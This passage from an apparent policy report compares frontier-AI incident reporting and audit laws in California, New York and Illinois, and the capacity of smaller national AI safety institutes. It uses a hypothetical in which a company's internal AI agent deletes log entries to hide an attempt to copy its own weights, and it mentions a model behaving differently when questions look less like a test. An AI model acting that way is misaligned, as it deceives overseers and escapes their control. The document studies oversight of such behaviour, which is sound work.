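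The law firm Cooley (2026) identifies independent audits as the main difference between Illinois's law and those of the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety.

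Illinois requires an expert audit. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the law requires the developer to publish, and other material reasonably needed for the audit. The developer may insist that the auditor read it on the company's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer may keep its redactions even if the agency or the attorney general asks for the report, so state officials have no right to see everything the auditor wrote.

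The auditor checks whether the developer follows its published framework and the law's other transparency rules, not whether the model is safe. Corvane's model scored below the threshold in the company's framework, so an auditor who only compared the score with the threshold would find no fault. A better auditor would ask whether the "low" danger rating was misleading, because the audit also covers the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

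Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers that obtained a certificate some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither version required a frontier developer to hire an auditor. In September 2026, Newsom was still asking his agencies how to require independent verification of safety frameworks.

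### Which design suits the material

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| Reporting begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Normal incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
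| Developers pay the administrative costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First yearly report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

An emergency agency is well suited to an ongoing incident because it already works with police, hospitals and utilities. But most of what developers send in a normal year will be risk summaries, which require slow technical reading. A financial regulator is more used to studying a company's confidential records and questioning what the company says about itself. But its examiners know banks, and would need training or new colleagues to recognise a model that behaves differently in tests than in use.

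Auditors can bring technical skill that a state would struggle to hire, but the developer pays them and probably decides whether to hire them again the next year. New York's design seems the strongest for using confidential reports, because its office can raise money, request more information and share what it receives. Adding Illinois's audits would make it stronger, provided the office received the full audit report.

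### One incident, three filings

Suppose that on Monday 6 March 2028, Corvane's engineers notice gaps in the logs of an AI agent the company uses internally. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, they have good reason to believe that the agent deleted the entries to hide an attempt to copy its own weights. Nobody is hurt, but the lawyers decide that this deception falls under the fourth category in California's list, which New York and Illinois also use.

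Corvane has until 9 a.m. on Friday 10 March to report to New York's office and to two recipients in Illinois. If Tuesday counts as the day of discovery, it has until Wednesday 22 March to tell Cal OES. All three states ask for much the same few facts, so the extra filing adds little work for Corvane.

The differing deadlines matter more to the governments. Suppose the engineers find out on 15 March how the agent got permission to edit the logs. Corvane includes this in its report to California. It may amend the reports it has already filed in New York and Illinois, but it does not have to. If it does not, those two states have an early, incomplete account, while California has a fuller one that arrived 12 days later.

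If a developer reports the same incident to all three states, they may not be able to compare the reports. New York can share its report with any other governmental body, but California and Illinois list only their own lawmakers, governor and agencies, and the federal government, as recipients. Each state's yearly report in January 2029 could then count the incident, and because these reports are anonymised, a reader who added them up might conclude that there had been three incidents.

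The three states may also each hire a specialist to read the same quarterly summary. They could instead agree on a single form and deadline and pay for a joint team to read the summaries, but California and Illinois would first need clearer permission to share them.

### The case for federal pre-emption

Congress could pass a law that overrides, or pre-empts, these state laws. Supporters can point out that dangerous models are a national problem, and that states have little access to the classified information needed to judge a report about nuclear weapons. A single federal recipient could also spare the states from competing for the same few experts. The state laws may also diverge. If California widens its definition of an incident and the others don't, a developer's lawyers will have to apply different tests to the same event within 72 hours.

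The federal government has already opposed one state AI law in court, joining xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, according to the law firm Akerman. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. That law was meant to control what AI systems decide, whereas Illinois mainly requires developers to disclose risks and submit to audits. A victory against a law like Colorado's would therefore not necessarily help in a case against one like Illinois's.

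The main argument against pre-emption is that there is no federal reporting duty to replace the state ones. If Congress overrode the state laws now, developers would be free to stop reporting. A federal scheme that rested only on an executive order could be ended by a later president. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. States can also try different designs, but people will learn little from comparing them unless the states publish how many reports a specialist read and what happened next.

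The state laws already offer a way to avoid duplicate reports without pre-emption. California can accept a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, even if the standard appears only in guidance. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard but fails to meet it breaks state law, so California could make voluntary federal guidance binding on that developer. New York has a similar clause but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if the standard also required independent audits.

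Congress should therefore create a federal reporting duty before it removes the state ones, and make sure the body receiving the reports has people who can understand them. It should also let that body share the reports with the states, whose police and hospitals would have to respond if an incident hurt people.

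## Smaller national institutes: what they can do alone and together

Most countries have no frontier developer and far fewer people than Britain who could test a model. Several have set up institutes anyway, usually without any power to demand information. Their governments, like those of American states, may receive reports that nobody on their staff can judge. Without a law requiring reports, developers may also have little reason to send them.

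Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the Japan AI Safety Institute, counted 31 staff in April, including people who also had other jobs. It concluded that the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models, and that it did not check models for backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions. The institute had produced only guides for companies because it lacked people and money.

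Headcount can't be the whole explanation. The plan gives both CAISI and Japan's institute about 30 staff in 2024, although the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) gives about 60 for the Japanese institute. CAISI had nevertheless carried out dozens of evaluations, with unreleased models from developers and help from experts in other agencies.

The table compares Japan with six other countries. "Unclear" means the information is missing from the main comparisons of institutes, though it may well be public, for example in a national budget.

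| | Host body | Staff | Budget | Legal power over developers | Tests published | Known agreements with developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Government technology agency (IPA) | 31 (April 2026) | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplement), ¥8.8 billion (fiscal 2025 supplement) | None of its own | Joint tests (2025) | Anthropic (October 2025) |
| South Korea | State-funded research institute (ETRI) | Unclear | Unclear | The science ministry's, since January 2026 | Joint tests (2025) | Unclear |
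| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Unclear | About A$11 million a year (undated) | None known | Joint tests (2024 and 2025), trial on a Google model (2026) | Google DeepMind, for that trial |
| Canada | Industry department | No figure on its website | C$50 million for expansion (June 2026) | None known | Joint tests (2025) | None on its website |
| France | Four existing bodies | Apparently not public | Apparently not public | None known | Joint tests (2025) | Unclear |
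| India | Electronics and IT ministry | Unclear | Unclear | None known | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia | Industry department | Unclear | A$29.4 million over four years (undated) | None known | Joint tests (2025) | Anthropic (2026) |

The Singaporean and Australian budgets come from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. The website Failure First gives A$29.9 million for Australia. The Canadian figure of C$50 million comes from Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. The ADM+S Centre had put Canada's earlier budget at around A$50 million over five years, so it is unclear how much of the C$50 million is new.

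The budget of Australia's AI Safety Institute averages about A$7 million a year. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Australian MP Kate Chaney argues for up to A$100 million a year.

Japan has already found more money, but finding staff will take longer. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for 200 staff, to match Britain. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the number would reach 60 in fiscal year 2026 and 100 in fiscal year 2028. The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend about 13 officials for one or two years. Only three would work on AI security and national security, while five would write guidelines for sectors such as health care, check data quality and study certification.

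The agreements with developers also differ in their terms. The Cabinet Office lists the main terms of Japan's agreement with Anthropic as exchanging information on evaluation methods, developing tools together, and discussing where the technology is going. None of these obliges Anthropic to show Japan an unreleased model. Australia's agreement goes further. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic will share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations. But an agreement with one company does not help with another company's incidents, such as OpenAI's Medicare breach.

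### Three ways to house an institute

Australia put its institute inside a ministry. Plans that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law show that officials had to set up a project board, confirm the budget, recruit technical staff, buy computers and then build a testing capability before the first test.

A unit inside a ministry has one employer and one set of rules for handling documents, and its staff can brief a minister directly. The drawbacks are civil-service pay and the ministry's other aims. An industry department, for example, exists partly to attract companies like Anthropic, so it has the same conflict of interest that some American lawmakers saw in the Commerce Department.

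France's INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, coordinates existing laboratories. It started in January 2025 under the secretariat that coordinates French defence and security policy, according to InDiplomacy. Its members are the national measurement laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer-science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms (LNE, 2025). LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years. France therefore started with experienced testers, although most of those evaluations must have been of systems much simpler than a frontier model. India, which announced its institute in January 2025, also planned to work through universities and other partners.

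Japan's experience shows what can go wrong with a coordinator. A government agency hosts the institute's secretariat, but 12 ministries and five research organisations take part. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a "virtual organization" that has to work under different information policies and is slow to respond because it has several layers of governance. The Cabinet Office adds that the institute does not direct the national laboratories and sometimes publishes their work under its own name. The electronics company NEC and other contractors built the evaluation tool that the institute released in September 2025. If Corvane sent its report to such a body, the biologist and the machine-learning specialist might work for different organisations and might not be allowed to send each other page 96.

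In Singapore and South Korea, the institutes belong to research organisations. Researchers can join without becoming civil servants, keep publishing, and work beside colleagues in related fields. This arrangement probably helped Singapore take a leading part in the international tests. But a university usually has open buildings, many foreign staff and students, and few people with security clearances, so it is a poor place for Corvane's appendix on pathogens. University researchers are also further from anyone who could order Corvane to act.

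Canada combines two of these designs. Its industry department leads the Canadian AI Safety Institute and draws on the National Research Council, while CIFAR, a research charity, funds outside scientists. In *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, Davidson (2026) reports that CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. The grants build a pool of experts the government could consult, but grant-holders don't read confidential reports for the government.

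### South Korea's institute and law

South Korea is the clearest case of a smaller country with both an institute and an AI law. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act also gives the institute a legal basis.

The relevant duties apply to "high-performance" AI systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations in total. (The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* instead gives the threshold in operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed.) Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, and report on this to the government. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and inspect the company.

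*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports the South Korean government's claim that the country is the first with legal safety duties for frontier AI. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The Korean threshold is ten times the EU's, and it may exclude the models the law was written for. A Korea Herald article, quoted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, reported in January 2026 that the government believed no existing model met it. This is surprising because American lawyers count a handful of models above the same figure, and outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, well over it. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use in training, so the ministry may be relying on what they declare or applying further conditions. If the government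 still believes no model meets the threshold, the reporting duty isn't being applied to any frontier developer, and the institute has no reports from them to read.

The penalties are also small. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000. At IFP's rate, that would pay for about three weeks of one technical employee's time. Companies can be fined for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation, among other things, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The order itself matters more to a large developer than the fine, because it could interrupt a service that Korean customers pay for.

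ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls the computing threshold blunt. It objects that the law burdens companies with process-heavy reporting instead of judging how their systems perform. That would be a serious weakness if officials only filed the reports, but Korea has an institute that could use them to decide what to test. If Corvane's model came under the law, the ministry could demand the missing appendix, the institute could explain what page 96 meant, and the ministry could then order a correction. This would need a rule that the ministry consults the institute before it decides, because the American dispute over Fable showed that such consultation cannot be assumed.

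### What the joint tests found

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

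The members ran three joint tests in the first year. For the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a text. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that the testers used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and studied how differences in method affected the results. The lessons were mainly about how to run such tests.

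Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second test, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. They tested two freely downloadable models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get past safeguards. The network presented the test in Paris in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

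The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the gap varied with the type of harm. The language model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, at rates that varied by language. A British or American team testing only in English would have missed both problems. Australia contributed before it had an institute, using researchers from its national science agency and elsewhere.

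The same nine members carried out the third test, which was on AI agents and was published in July 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants focused on how to test agents and drew few conclusions about particular models.

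These exercises showed that institutes with very different budgets can agree on a method and divide up the work, but not that they can exchange secrets. The first two used models that anyone could download, and the third used tasks from public benchmarks. The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises also do not include the United States, where most frontier developers are.

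The network has since focused more on evaluation methods. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results and draw out a model's full ability, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Sharing under separate confidentiality terms

An institute in the network is still bound by its agreements with developers. If Corvane gave its appendix to UK AISI on condition that nobody else read it, UK AISI cannot show it to Japan's institute. Members can freely share their own software, statistical methods and results on public models. They need the developer's consent to share its documents, and probably also to share what they learned from testing an unreleased model.

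In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. Both countries have frontier companies, so their institutes hold most of the material that the other members lack. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. It suggests that evaluators could send details of a jailbreak securely to network members and give the public only a general description. That is a sensible default for findings an institute is free to share, but it cannot override a contract that restricts sharing.

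An institute that cannot share a finding can sometimes share the questions that led to it. Suppose UK AISI has found that Corvane's model scores 57% on questions that look less like a test, but is not allowed to tell anyone. UK AISI wrote the questions, so it could send them to Japan's institute, which could run them and find the same problem if it also had access to the model. Corvane might object that the choice of questions gives away the finding, and each copy sent makes the questions more likely to leak into a model's training data. Japan's agreement with Anthropic, at least in the terms the Cabinet Office lists, would not guarantee the access needed to run the questions.

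It would be simpler to ask for permission at the start, in an agreement that names which network members may read each kind of material. Corvane might refuse to name all ten, because more readers make a leak more likely. But it might accept two or three members with secure systems, or agree to share only a short statement that a particular claim had failed a check.

### Choices for a small state

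A small institute can do useful work if it specialises. Testing 16 models once a year for one of the four risks in the EU's Code would take about six full-time people, compared with 24 for all four. Part of Japan's new funding already goes towards the safety of Japanese-language output and of robots that work beside people, where its laboratories are strong.

But Japan's roadmap also includes chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright, and one commenter in the Cabinet Office's consultation said the institute should set priorities. France's INESIA has suggested a way to do this. According to UK AISI, INESIA advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and which result would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something.

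The main objection to specialising is that a model may be dangerous in an area the institute doesn't cover. An expert in Japanese-language safeguards could read Corvane's whole report and miss a problem with its biology score. A specialised institute still needs a generalist who can recognise a warning and knows which partner to call.

Pooling staff could fill the gaps. Four countries with six testers each could take one risk each and together cover all four risks for the 16 models. Shared tests can also be more precise. In an example from the Canadian institute, a model scores 83% on 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If four institutes each wrote 100 comparable questions and the model still scored 83%, the interval would shrink to about 79% to 86%.

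Governments already pool money for research. In July 2025, Britain and Canada announced the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on controlling AI. Four Canadian projects joined it, each receiving up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Researchers can publish that work, but a pooled team reading Corvane's report would need clearances that every government accepted and Corvane's permission to share the report. If one country withdrew, the others would also lose the quarter of the tests assigned to it, perhaps just before a release.

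Relying on a larger partner's findings takes the fewest resources. A country with two good readers could learn a great deal from UK AISI's published reports and ask British staff about anything unclear. But its government would have no control over what the partner tested or published, and CAISI's halt in June 2026 showed how quickly a partner's findings can stop coming. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some experts at a private meeting in Ottawa doubted whether the United States was acting in good faith on AI safety and wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to work together instead.

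Market access is the only one of these options that gives a small state real power over a developer. A country can make reporting a condition of selling there, as South Korea has done in principle, but the developer can stay away or launch late. Suppose a country provides 1% of Corvane's $20 billion annual revenue. Corvane would probably file a report to keep that $200 million, but it might give up the sales to avoid handing over its most sensitive files, especially if other countries were likely to ask for the same. The US government might also object, since CAISI's duties include protecting American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

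France avoids much of this problem because it belongs to the EU, a market of 27 countries, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents on behalf of them all. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have no such body, but they could adopt the same reporting duty and the same form. Developers would then have to write only one report for all four countries, and would risk losing four markets instead of one if they refused.
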